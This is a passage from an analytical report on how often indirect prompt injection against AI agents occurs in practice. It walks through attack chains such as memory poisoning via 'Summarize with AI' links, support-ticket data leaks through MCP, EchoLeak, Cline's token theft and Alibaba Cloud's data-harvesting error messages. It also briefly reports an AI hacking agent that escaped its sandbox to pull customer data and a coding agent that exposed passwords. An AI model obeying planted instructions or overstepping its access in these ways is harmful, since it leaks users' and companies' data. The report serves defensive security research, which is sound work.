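*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, grades planted text by the apparent intent of whoever wrote it. Jokes and polite requests not to copy a page are low severity. Attempts to sway a decision, such as a hiring recommendation or a review, are medium. Attempts to take money or to get a scam past a safety check are high. Attempts to destroy data, extract secrets or crash systems are critical.

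This scale is useful for sorting, but it measures the harm that would follow if the text worked, because Unit 42 could rarely see whether it did. A hidden line telling an AI to delete its database therefore gets the critical grade, even if a bored web developer wrote it. Unit 42 also gave that grade to a copyright notice at the foot of a personal website, which it interpreted as an attempt to obtain a company's contact data. A page that impersonates a betting site and asks AI systems to recommend it as the only trusted source gets only a high grade, although its author is much more likely to be a criminal.

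The most common intents in Unit 42's data were irrelevant output (28.6 percent), data destruction (14.2 percent) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5 percent). Its figure for data destruction is far higher than the roughly 1 percent that Khodayari and colleagues report for command-running text. The samples differ because Unit 42's data came from its own security products, which look for dangerous pages, so it will contain more malicious text than the web as a whole. Readers can't correct for this without the number of cases behind the percentages, which Unit 42 doesn't give.

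Several of Unit 42's examples are meant to make an agent spend money. One page promotes running shoes, another a paid software plan and a third a donation. Two related websites contain instructions to send $5,000 through an online payment service. The payment account has the same name as one of the websites, which a careful thief would avoid, so these instructions may be a joke. None of the pages targets a particular company, and each would work only on an agent that happens to visit it and can make payments.

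The best evidence of criminal intent is a page that Unit 42 reported in December 2025. It advertises "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contains 24 hidden attempts to convince an AI ad reviewer that the page has already passed a check. The author hid them in many ways, including invisible type, encoded text and text that a script assembles only after the page has loaded. Labels in the code give each method a number and a name, as if someone were working through a list. Unlike the pranks, this text had a clear commercial purpose and a suitable target, since many advertising platforms use software to screen what they publish. The page is good evidence that a scammer thought injection was worth trying, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has fooled a working ad-review system.

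### Vendors and the "Summarize with AI" button

Vendors are the best-documented class of attacker. In February 2026, Microsoft published a study of links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. It reviewed such links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts written to plant promotional text in the assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services and software. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning.

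A vendor can add to the memory that an assistant keeps between sessions, without touching the user's account:

1. The vendor puts a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. The button is a link to a popular assistant, and the end of the link contains a prompt that the vendor wrote.
2. An employee of another company clicks the button to save time. The browser opens the assistant, where the employee is already logged in, and the prompt runs as if the employee had typed it.
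3. The prompt asks for a summary of the post. It also asks the assistant to remember the vendor as a trusted source, or as the best in its field. The employee gets the summary, and the assistant may save the other part to its memory.
4. Weeks later, the employee asks the assistant to compare suppliers. The assistant's software adds the saved memories to the context, where the vendor's sentence looks like the employee's own preference.
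5. The assistant favours the vendor, and the vendor makes the shortlist.

The text from the button enters the context as the user's own message, whereas the hotel customer's ticket was fetched by a tool. A model that ranks its sources perfectly would therefore still obey the button's text, and a defence that checks only documents and web pages would miss it.

The first two steps are common practice among the 31 companies. Microsoft demonstrated the third with a made-up website, which then appeared in an assistant's stored memories as a trusted source. Microsoft says the method's success varies between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer work in its own Copilot. The last two steps are hypothetical. In Microsoft's scenario, a finance chief signs a contract worth millions with a cloud provider because of a button clicked weeks earlier. Microsoft doesn't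 report any real purchase that changed in this way, or how many people clicked the links.

A biased memory could still affect a real purchase, because the early stages of buying are informal. An employee who asks for "five good suppliers" rarely records how the assistant chose them, and a supplier left off the list has no chance to complain. A large contract usually goes through bids and references, which would expose a poor product, though not always a slightly worse one. Small subscriptions get less scrutiny, so a planted preference would probably affect them most.

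The technique costs a vendor almost nothing. Microsoft traced many of the links to free tools, including a code package called CiteMET and plugins that add the buttons to a website. Their makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Someone in a marketing department can install one believing it is ordinary search optimisation, which means adjusting a website so that search engines rank it higher. The 31 companies used the technique under their own names, which fits the earlier argument that vendors can pass such text off as marketing.

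Thirty-one companies in two months is a small number given how much email Microsoft handles. It is also surely an undercount, because most of these buttons are on websites and the study covered only links sent by email. The search terms may also have shaped the results. Microsoft reports that every prompt contained wording such as "remember" or "trusted source", and the queries it recommends to customers search for those words. If its researchers used similar queries, they would have missed vendors who phrased the request differently.

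Other studies found the same motive by other methods. Of the 139 websites in Khodayari and colleagues' reputation category, 35 promote content or products and 85 demand positive reviews. Unit 42 found a spa in Costa Rica that uses hidden text to ask for a favourable write-up and comparisons with its competitors. Most of this text targets consumers and AI search engines, but some of Microsoft's examples target businesses. In one of these, a seller of sales software tries to put a whole product description into the assistant's memory.

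Microsoft also warns that a vendor's self-promotion could make a later attack by someone else more likely to succeed, though it hasn't measured this risk. Many of the websites have comments or forums, and an assistant that has learned to trust a website may also trust a stranger's comment there.

### Hidden text in job applications

Very little measurement supports the common stories of applicants who hide instructions in their CVs. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 texts promoting a job candidate, on 40 pages across 23 websites. Unit 42 describes a personal website that calls its owner extremely qualified and includes an instruction for other AI readers to stay away. Unit 42 regards earlier reports of "hire me" text in CVs as anecdotal or low in impact.

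These texts are on public web pages, but most applicants upload a file to an employer's website or send it to a recruiter, and Common Crawl doesn't collect those files. The 48 cases confirm that some applicants try this, but they aren't enough to estimate what share do. None of these studies examined CVs submitted for a job.

An employer or recruitment platform could count hidden instructions in CVs with little effort by comparing the text that software extracts from each CV with the text a person sees on the page. Someone would then have to read the differences, because not all hidden text contains instructions. Long before language models, applicants were copying keywords from job advertisements into their CVs in white type so that simple matching software would rank them higher. Counting those keywords as injections would inflate the result.

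Employers plant instructions too. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions in job application processes for any AI to include a particular word or sign in its answer. This reveals which applicants use an agent. So a hidden instruction in a hiring workflow may come from the employer or the applicant.

### Criminal tools for sale

*Notes from Underground*, a report by Proofpoint, another security company, describes tools on sale in closed criminal forums. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, dates the report to July. The sellers offer four kinds of generator, which produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, all containing hidden instructions. Prices start at around $150 a month.

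The calendar invitations exploit mail software that often adds an invitation to the recipient's calendar before the recipient accepts it. An agent that summarises the week's meetings may therefore read the text without anyone having opened the message. In Proofpoint's example, the agenda contains instructions for the agent to upload financial data and then delete the instructions. The PDF generator seems less reliable because, as Proofpoint points out, it can place text in a part of the file that an agent may never process. But the file looks like an ordinary confidentiality agreement, and VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, did not flag it.

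Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and says it hasn't yet seen hidden instructions used regularly or at scale. Underhill's headline goes further and implies that criminals have already made the switch. An advertisement doesn't prove that a tool works or that anyone has bought it. Rapid7, a security company that reviewed the market for criminal AI products, says there is little independent verification of what many of them can do. It also describes how the name WormGPT stayed in use as a brand after the original tool's creator shut it down in August 2023.

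The subscription's price of $150 a month does not hold criminals back. In a recent fraud campaign, each fake invoice asked for about $88,000. A single extra payment of that size would cover the subscription for nearly 49 years, before the costs of moving the money. Proofpoint speculates that criminals have had little reason to change because deceiving people still works so well. This is consistent with the first premise of the cost-benefit argument, although it is one company's reading of its own data. Proofpoint expects more attacks on AI systems as companies deploy more of them.

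### Injections in email

Most of the injections that security companies report finding in real email target spam and phishing filters. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an early example from September 2025, a fake Booking.com invoice. Its hidden text included remarks in several languages and an instruction for any language model to classify the message as benign.

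Bertiger and Wescott, who work at the email security company Sublime Security, wrote in spring 2026 that such attempts to mislead filters were the most common kind of injection they saw. Their two examples contain no instructions. One scam message hides the small print of a real Adidas newsletter, and the other a passage from a romance novel. In both, the sender hopes that a filter will see enough harmless text to let the message through. Spammers have padded their messages like this for decades. Bertiger and Wescott say that less than 1 percent are the familiar kind of injection that tells a model to ignore its instructions, but they don't say what the percentage is of.

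In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, also from Sublime, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in June that almost all the injections they were seeing were attempts to get a harmless verdict from a filter. Sublime's vocabulary makes these figures easy to misunderstand. Its *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "indirect" for text that misleads a filter and "direct" for text that tells an agent to do something. In the usual terminology, which this report follows, both are indirect if they arrive by email. When Sublime's researchers found that most of what they saw was "indirect", they meant that few people were attacking mail assistants.

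Bertiger and Wescott give two possible reasons. They suggest that developers already defend against the well-known attacks, so criminals have moved on to other methods. They also expect attacks on mail assistants to stay rare until such assistants are common. The second explanation seems more likely for criminals who copy what pays, since few would write instructions for an assistant that most inboxes don't have.

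By the autumn, injections aimed at assistants had begun to appear in ordinary fraud. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice scam that Sublime observed on 22 October. The senders posed as founders or chief executives of the target company and wrote mostly to its financial controllers. They attached invoices in the name of a North American cybersecurity company, made up a chain of earlier replies and offered a 10 percent discount that was about to expire. The message also contained an instruction for AI agents, written in tiny white Unicode tag characters, which computers can read but screens don't display.

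This is the extra paragraph we would expect from the cost-benefit argument, since adding it took the senders almost no effort. They were strangers who impersonated a supplier and the company's own executives. Nothing Trent describes suggests that they controlled a real account at either firm, so they weren't compromised partners.

Another security company, Barracuda, reported a similar combination on 7 October. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, explains that the email had a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for the reader's assistant. If the person ignored the email, the assistant's summary might still call it urgent. The email came from a public-sector domain and had the same sender and recipient address, which made it look like internal mail. The criminal may have taken over a real mailbox or forged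 the address, and only a takeover would make this a case of a compromised partner.

Barracuda also describes an invoice email with hidden instructions for an assistant to add a false priority task, changing a supplier's payment details, to its summary. This attack needs an assistant that summarises email and an employee who trusts the summary, which far more companies have than agents that can make payments. It is also more like phishing than other injections are, because a person still has to act.

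Hidden text is weaker evidence of an attack on an agent than it was a year ago. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, found phishers using the same invisible characters as prompt injections to break up suspicious words so that email filters miss them. These emails may contain no instructions for an AI, so a security company that labels every email with invisible characters as an injection will overcount injections.

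Email security companies are well placed to show that a particular message existed, who received it, when it arrived and how its author hid the text. This establishes that some fraudsters now write for AI readers. It usually doesn't show that an agent obeyed, because the company stops the message before delivery or never sees what the customer's assistant does with it. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign it reported was, and one dated campaign is little guide to next month. These companies also count only what their detectors catch among their own customers, and they sell protection against what they count. I would give most weight to their statements that play the problem down, such as Proofpoint's admission that it hasn't seen regular use and Sublime's figure of less than 1 percent.

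### Inboxes, ticket queues and internal documents

Enterprise agents mostly read content that none of these studies could search. Google and Khodayari et al. saw only public pages, and Microsoft saw only links in email. Email security companies scan private inboxes, but they publish examples and percentages without saying how many messages they checked. None of these sources gives an attempt rate, which is how often a given class of attacker plants an instruction, per item of content or per person per year.

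As a result, this evidence shows almost nothing about customers. They write into ticket queues, review forms and upload pages, which only the company and its software suppliers can read. The lack of published cases could mean that customers rarely plant instructions, or that nobody has looked. A support team that reads its tickets through an agent is also less likely to notice an odd paragraph than one that reads them directly.

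Insiders are missing for the same reason. Web crawlers don't reach shared folders, wikis or internal chat, and an email filter that checks only incoming mail doesn't scan messages between colleagues. A criminal who controls a supplier's mailbox is a partial exception. Those messages do pass through the filter, but it is less likely to flag them because they come from a genuine address.

The web rate of one page in 124,000 can't fill these gaps, because website owners wrote most of the text it counts to deal with crawlers and have no reason to put it in a support ticket or a contract. A company could get a better number by randomly sampling its own tickets, supplier documents and shared files, extracting all the text, including hidden text, and having someone read whatever is addressed to an AI. If 10,000 sampled tickets contained no injection, the true rate would probably be below about 3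 in 10,000. That would still allow up to about 300 attempts a year in a queue of a million tickets.

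## Case reports of attacks through email, forms, tickets and code

Most of the public evidence on attacks through inboxes, ticket queues and code projects comes from case reports, each describing one attack on one product. Case reports are a poor way to count attackers, but a good one traces planted text from where it entered to where data left. It also usually identifies who planted the text, which researchers could mostly only guess from the web scans.

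Researchers planted the instructions in most of these cases. In a demonstration, they plant text in a system they own or have permission to test, then publish what happened. The use is malicious when someone plants text to affect an agent without its owner's consent. Security companies describe both in similar terms, so readers easily confuse them. For instance, a CVE number only identifies an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, and a severity score out of 10 rates the damage a flaw would allow, so neither shows that anyone has used the flaw against a victim.

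| Entry point | Case | Who could have written the text | Way out | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Anyone with an employee's address | Address of an image | Researchers |
| Web form | ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce, 2025 | Any visitor to the website | An approved web address | Researchers |
| Support ticket | Supabase connection, 2025 | Any customer | The ticket itself | Researchers |
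| Support ticket | Atlassian connection, 2025 | Anyone who can file a ticket | The ticket itself | Researchers |
| Code project | "Comment and Control", 2026 | Anyone with a GitHub account | GitHub itself | Researchers |
| Code project | Cline, 2026 | Anyone with a GitHub account | A stolen publishing token | Unknown intruder |
| Supplier software | Amazon Q extension, 2025 | Anyone able to change the extension's code | None needed, since the aim was deletion | Intruder |
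| Supplier's service | Alibaba Cloud, 2026 | The supplier | A network address in the text | The supplier |

### Email from a stranger

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a user's work email, chats and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that a stranger could make Copilot leak that data by sending one email. They called the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Microsoft finished the patch in May and Aim Labs published its report in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

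To answer a question, Copilot first searches the user's mail and files for relevant passages, which its software adds to the context. If a stranger's email is among them, its instructions enter the same context as confidential material, and Aim Labs found that those instructions could extract anything in that context. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe the chain of failures this took. The email had to get past a classifier that Microsoft uses to spot injections, and the answer had to get past a filter that removes suspicious links. The data then left in the address of an image, which loads without a click.

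Researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email. The victim still has to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email, so the attacker can't choose when the attack happens, and Copilot may never retrieve an email on a subject the victim is unlikely to ask about.

The title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its kind. Many companies were using the product, but the attackers were researchers. Microsoft said that no bad actor had accessed user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called the attack an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products.

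On 3 December 2026, after EchoLeak had been patched, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more ways to steal data from Copilot with an email that nobody opens. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, and that a documented block on outbound traffic from the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain such code, failed. Microsoft patched the three on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. The researchers, at the security company Cato Networks, know of no real attack that used these methods.

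Office assistants are hard to secure by patching because they have so many outbound channels. Each patch closes one route, but anyone can still send the email and the model may still obey it, so researchers look for another route. But Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers, so the company can protect every customer at once. EchoLeak and ReLeak had already been fixed when the reports on them were published, so criminals who learned of them from those reports could not use them.

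### Web forms

Salesforce's Agentforce platform lets companies build AI agents that work with their records of customers and sales leads. Many companies also use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, a website form where prospective buyers leave their details. Noma Security found that text typed into this form could make an agent leak customer data. Every organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on was exposed. Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and its severity score is 9.4 (The Hacker News, 2025).

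The form exists so that strangers can put text into the company's customer database, and sales staff want the agent to read that text. A cautious company might delete email from unknown senders, but doing the same with form submissions would defeat the form's purpose.

The outbound channel was more unusual. Salesforce restricted where data could go, but one permitted domain had expired, so anyone who registered it could have received whatever agents sent there. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* says that Salesforce took the domain back and began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses. These measures limit where an agent's output can go, but an agent that reads a planted lead could still follow its instructions in other ways, such as by changing a record.

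Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the fixes were in place by 8 September and that Noma's findings became public on 25 September. It also passes on advice to audit existing leads for unusual submissions. This is a useful test for past attacks because a planted lead stays in the database with its arrival date, whereas a spam filter can delete a planted email.

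### Support tickets

Researchers have demonstrated an attack close to the invented hotel example at the start of this report. Supabase hosts databases for other companies' software and lets AI agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis set up a test database with a default Supabase connection and attacked it through a support ticket. The steps below combine the accounts in Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) and Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025).

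1. A company keeps its support tickets and its private records in one database. A feature called row-level security lets each customer see only the rows that belong to them. A customer files a ticket that contains instructions for an AI agent.
2. The ticket is stored as ordinary text in the table of tickets and waits there.
3. A developer at the company asks for the latest tickets in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent fetches them through the MCP connection.
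4. The connection uses an administrator's credential, to which row-level security does not apply. The agent takes the customer's text for part of its job and reads private records that the customer could not have opened.
5. The agent writes those records into a text field of the ticket, as instructed.
6. The customer looks at the ticket again and reads them there.

Nothing leaves the company's systems until the last step, when the customer views a page that customers are supposed to view, so a list of trusted web addresses like Salesforce's would have made no difference. Read-only access to the database would have prevented the fifth step, and access limited to the tickets table would have prevented the fourth.

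On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, a Supabase employee responded to the findings. The employee said the company was working on permissions that would let users choose which services the model can reach and whether it can write to them. It also planned clearer warnings and a model to detect injections, which the employee conceded would be imperfect. Another participant compared such filtering to cleaning up a stranger's program before running it with full trust, which in the participant's view has never worked.

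The Supabase employee also complained that General Analysis had not followed the company's disclosure process or answered its messages. The order of disclosure affects how a case is reported, because a vendor told in private can fix the flaw and describe it in its own terms before a researcher publishes a more alarming headline. Here the headline was that the connection could leak an "entire SQL database", which is accurate for the set-up that General Analysis tested, though a company that had given its agent narrower permissions would have lost less.

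Atlassian, which makes the ticketing system Jira Service Management, launched its own MCP connection in May 2025. A month later, Cato Networks (2025) demonstrated that instructions in an outsider's ticket could take effect when an employee used an AI feature on it. The agent acted with the employee's privileges, so it could copy internal data into the ticket or alter internal records, even though the outsider never logged in to an internal system. Cato showed only that the attack was possible, and went on to describe how its own product can restrict AI tools.

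Closing an agent's outbound channels is also harder than an administrator may think. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* (August 2026) demonstrates an attack on Rovo, Atlassian's agent for its customers, that sent the contents of Jira tickets and internal documents to a test server despite an organisation-wide restriction on web search.

All these cases are demonstrations, so they show that a customer could attack a company this way, but not how many customers try. The Supabase case suggests that the most exposed companies are those that give broad credentials to agents that read customer tickets. The customer only had to guess that someone would eventually read tickets through an agent, and the damage depended almost entirely on the credential the developer had given it.

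### Code repositories

Coding agents increasingly run without a person present. On GitHub, a project can start an agent automatically whenever someone opens an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). These jobs often hold the credentials they need to test or publish the software. On a public project, anyone with an account can write the text that starts the job.

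In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University showed that instructions in GitHub titles, descriptions and comments could hijack three widely used agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's own Copilot Agent, as SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports. Some of the text was hidden from human readers, and the agents gave up keys and access tokens. Guan named the method "Comment and Control" because an attacker can use GitHub both to send the instructions and to collect the results. The name is a pun on "command and control", the term for the servers from which intruders direct infected computers.

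All three vendors paid Guan's team a bounty for reporting a flaw. None of them published a security advisory or requested a CVE number, according to Claw Times, which cites *The Register*. The lack of advisories matters more for coding agents than for Copilot in an office suite, because each project configures its own automated jobs and chooses their credentials. A maintainer with a risky configuration would have had to come across the research in the news.

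By then, an attacker had used the same kind of weakness against a real company. Cline is a coding agent that programmers install from npm, a public registry of software packages. OSV (2026), a public database of software flaws, records that at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used a stolen publishing token to release a new version of Cline's command-line tool. The intruder had added one instruction to the package, which made any computer that installed it also install OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent, without asking the owner.

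The attacker got the token through an AI agent that Cline used to sort incoming issues. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays the most widely repeated account, in which the attacker wrote instructions in an issue's title and the agent followed them. The remaining steps are less certain. An agent that sorts issues shouldn't be able to publish software, so the attacker needed a way to get from the sorting job to the publishing job. The catalogue entry by isotope13 names cache poisoning, in which an intruder alters files that one automated job saves for others to reuse. A job that holds the publishing token then picks up the altered files. The security company Socket called this route "suspected" in the title of its analysis, as listed in Plushcap's *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised via Suspected Cache Poisoning Attack*.

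Cline had removed the sorting agent before the false version appeared but, as isotope13 notes, had not revoked the token. Removing the agent closed the entry point to new attackers, but anyone who had already copied the token could still use it. Removing the faulty code fixes an ordinary software flaw, but after an injection a company also has to identify everything the agent could reach and assume that it leaked.

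The false version remained current for about eight hours. Cline published a clean version at 11:23, marked the false one as obsolete seven minutes later and revoked the token. Cline also changed its publishing process so that the registry now verifies which automated job built a release, instead of accepting a stored token from anyone who holds it.

There were about 4,000 downloads in those eight hours. A headline relayed by LWN described these as 4,000 "developer machines", but automated systems also download packages, often repeatedly, so the number of people affected was probably smaller. Cline reported no theft of user data, and OpenClaw is legitimate software, though it has wide access to any computer it runs on. Whoever held the token could just as easily have distributed a program that steals passwords. The choice of OpenClaw suggests a prank, an advertisement or a warning more than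 a plan to make money, but the reports don't establish the motive.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a stranger's planted text can cause a real loss at a company. It also shows the limits of sorting attackers by class, because the same attack fits two classes. Cline was attacked by a stranger with a GitHub account, but the companies whose programmers installed the update were harmed through a compromised partner, a genuine supplier whose publishing credential an intruder controlled.

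### Supplier software and services

An intruder can also plant instructions in the agent's own software. In July 2025, an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant for the code editor Visual Studio Code, contained a planted instruction to wipe the user's files. The person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had been given administrator credentials after submitting a pull request on 13 July. The altered version, 1.84.0, came out on 17 July, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025).

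AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, confirmed in a security bulletin that the intruder had obtained an access token and used it to add code to the extension's public repository. Amazon's release process then included that code automatically. The company replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It found that the planted code had reached users but could not run because of a syntax error, so no customer lost anything. SC Media reports more than 964,000 total installations of the extension. This is an upper limit on how many people received the altered version, since many would not have updated in those few days.

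An instruction in the assistant's own code has the developer's authority, so ranking sources correctly would not have protected Amazon's customers. The only barriers were Amazon's checks on code changes, which failed, and the intruder's mistake.

CyberInsider reports that the intruder's stated aim was to expose "AI security theater". If that was the real aim, the attack was closer to vandalism meant to make a point than to crime for profit, and Herley's argument doesn't cover it. Nor was it research as usually defined, because Amazon had not agreed to the test and the text targeted the computers of people who had no part in the dispute.

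#### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

The best-documented case from late 2026 involves a supplier that wrote the instructions itself. At the start of December, a developer was using an AI agent to run ordinary queries on Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud computing provider, through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, calls to several services began to fail. Some of the error responses contained a 7,153-byte block of English text written for the agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes what it asked for:

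- the computer's login name, its public internet address and the email address attached to the developer's code
- the agent's name and model, which it was to look up in the computer's settings and configuration files
- the location of the project's code
- the agent's task, its instructions and limits, and the tools it was allowed to use.

The text presented this as a technical requirement for completing the request and gave a network address for the reply. The developer's queries did not require any of the information. He supplied none of it and described the episode on V2EX, a Chinese forum.

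He also checked whether someone other than Alibaba Cloud could have inserted the text. He repeated the requests with a separate program that verified the server's certificate, which proves whose server is answering, and the certificate belonged to the company. His computer had no extra certificate that would have let an intruder rewrite the traffic. The text appeared only when the request included the exact string that the official tool uses to identify itself. When he changed the string slightly, the server returned ordinary errors. These tests came from one person's computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the result.

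On 2 December, Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had written the text as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by the high rate of requests from the developer's agent. It said it would use the details only for security, act in future only on conclusive evidence of malicious use, and stop sending countermeasures in the form of prompts. The request rate does not fully explain the case, because the developer received the text in response to a single request. His account may have been flagged because of an earlier hour of heavy use.

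Alibaba Cloud asked a customer's agent to search the customer's computer and report back. The agent's standing instructions alone could reveal what a company is building and how it protects it. A supplier may have good reasons to find out whether a person or a program is using its service, and some website owners request telltale words for the same purpose, but a telltale word does no harm to the reader of the answer. Alibaba Cloud could have refused the requests to its service and asked the account holder to explain them. Instead, it addressed the agent, the only participant that might comply without telling anyone. By this report's definition, that makes Alibaba Cloud an attacker, though nothing in the published material suggests it was after money.

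There is no evidence that any agent sent the data, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any, so only the attempt is confirmed. The case is still unusually good evidence about vendors because the supplier admitted writing the text. Alibaba Cloud described the text as a security measure, whereas the 31 companies with "Summarize with AI" buttons could call theirs marketing. It also had far more valuable write access than a web page provides, since an agent that manages cloud servers must read the responses to its own commands. A defence based on trusting official tools and valid certificates would have let the text through.

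The discovery also depended on luck, because the errors interrupted a developer who read the raw responses and knew how to test them. If the agent had been running unattended and had followed the instructions, the company using it might have noticed only that some queries were slow.

#### Fraudsters who imitate suppliers

Criminals who are not suppliers can exploit the same trust in technical material. ThreatCluster's *Zscaler AI Manipulation Campaigns Exploit Indirect Prompt Injection Techniques* summarises two campaigns that the security company Zscaler identified in August 2026. One disguised a payment scam as documentation for programmers, so that an agent reading the page to learn how a service works would send money to the attackers. The other used a web address almost identical to a real cryptocurrency platform's and tried to make agents rank the false site highly. Both groups manipulated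 search results to bring agents to their pages. This is malicious use with a clear profit motive, but the summary names no victim.

### Incidents that involve AI but no planted text

Many breaches linked to AI were in the news in the autumn of 2026, but most of the prominent ones are irrelevant to injection. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how, in September, Spain's data protection agency reported the country's first personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. The attacker used the agent as a tool in that case, whereas in an injection the agent belongs to the victim.

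In November, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) grouped breaches at three software companies and described hackers who steal access to AI services and use AI tools to speed up attacks. Two days later, WorkOS changed its account of its breach. *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a security researcher had come forward. The researcher had been testing an AI hacking agent, which left its isolated environment and took customer records from an internal sales tool, though no one had meant to attack WorkOS.

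An agent can also leak secrets with no outsider involved. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all the settings stored on the computer and exposed working passwords. The result would have looked the same if an instruction planted in the project had told it to do this.

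A database of "AI incidents" will contain all of these, so its total is a poor measure of how often attackers plant instructions. A case counts as an injection only if there is evidence of the planted text itself, and preferably evidence that the agent read it before acting.

### Which attacks become public

Researchers choose famous products. Copilot appears in this section because of EchoLeak and ReLeak, but two other reports about it came out between them. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) appeared in June, and TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* followed in August. A flaw in a product with millions of users gets more attention than the same flaw in a small company's invoice agent, which outsiders may never have tested. So the number of reports about Copilot doesn't show that it is less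 safe than its competitors, and it may well be safer because it has been attacked and patched so often.

Bounties add to the effect because they pay researchers for successful attacks, such as getting an agent to leak passwords, but not for failed attempts. The published record therefore leaves out the failures, and nobody can calculate a success rate from it. Many researchers also work for companies that sell protection, which gives them a second reason to publish striking results. These results can appear in quick succession. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within a ten-day period in July.

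Victims have an incentive to stay quiet. A company that discovers an injection can often fix the problem and tell no one. If it must report a leak of personal data, it may be able to do so without explaining that an agent followed instructions in a stranger's email. The Amazon Q case became prominent after the intruder contacted a journalist, and according to BeyondMachines, Amazon first acknowledged it in its bulletin of 23 July. Alibaba Cloud made its statement after a customer had posted the evidence. Attackers who want attention are overrepresented in the public record, because a thief who wants to use the same route again has no reason to contact a journalist.

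Other victims don't know they were attacked. In the Supabase demonstration, as in the hotel example, the database log would show only permitted actions. To establish the cause, an investigator needs the ticket, the agent's full context at that moment and the sequence of its tool calls. Few of these survive unless the company decided beforehand to keep them, and planted text can include an instruction to delete itself, as in the calendar invitations that Proofpoint found on sale. Even WorkOS, which noticed an unusual number of queries and traced them to the right tool, got its explanation from the researcher who came forward.

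Some headlines distort the record in the other direction by making research look like real attacks. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls the ReLeak research a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) is also about a flaw that researchers uncovered. Security companies use similar language. In late October, more than seven weeks after Salesforce had fixed ForcedLeak, Varonis (2025) described it as "not theoretical" and "actively exploitable". The second phrase closely resembles "actively exploited", the industry's term for flaws that criminals are using.

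Some catalogues distinguish exercises from real attacks. PromptRiskDB's *Living Off AI* labels the Atlassian case an "Exercise". If there is no such label, a reader can look for a named victim, the date of the attack and a statement from the affected company. The Cline case has all three, but EchoLeak has no named victim or attack date.

### Demonstrations outnumber confirmed thefts

Of the cases above, nine are demonstrations or series of demonstrations by researchers, and only Cline's involves a known theft traced to planted text. The exact ratio means little because it depends on the choice of cases. But the imbalance is real, and both sceptics and salespeople draw unsupported conclusions from it.

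The number of demonstrations depends on how many researchers are looking and what they are paid, so it can rise with no change in crime. The number of published thefts depends on how many people try, how often the agent obeys and the theft succeeds, how often the victim notices and finds the cause, and how often anyone publishes the case. A low number could result from any of these being small.

If one theft in 100 were noticed, traced to an injection and published, a year with one published theft would suggest about 100 actual thefts, though by chance the true number could be anywhere from about 3 to about 550. If half of all thefts were published, the estimate would be about two. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

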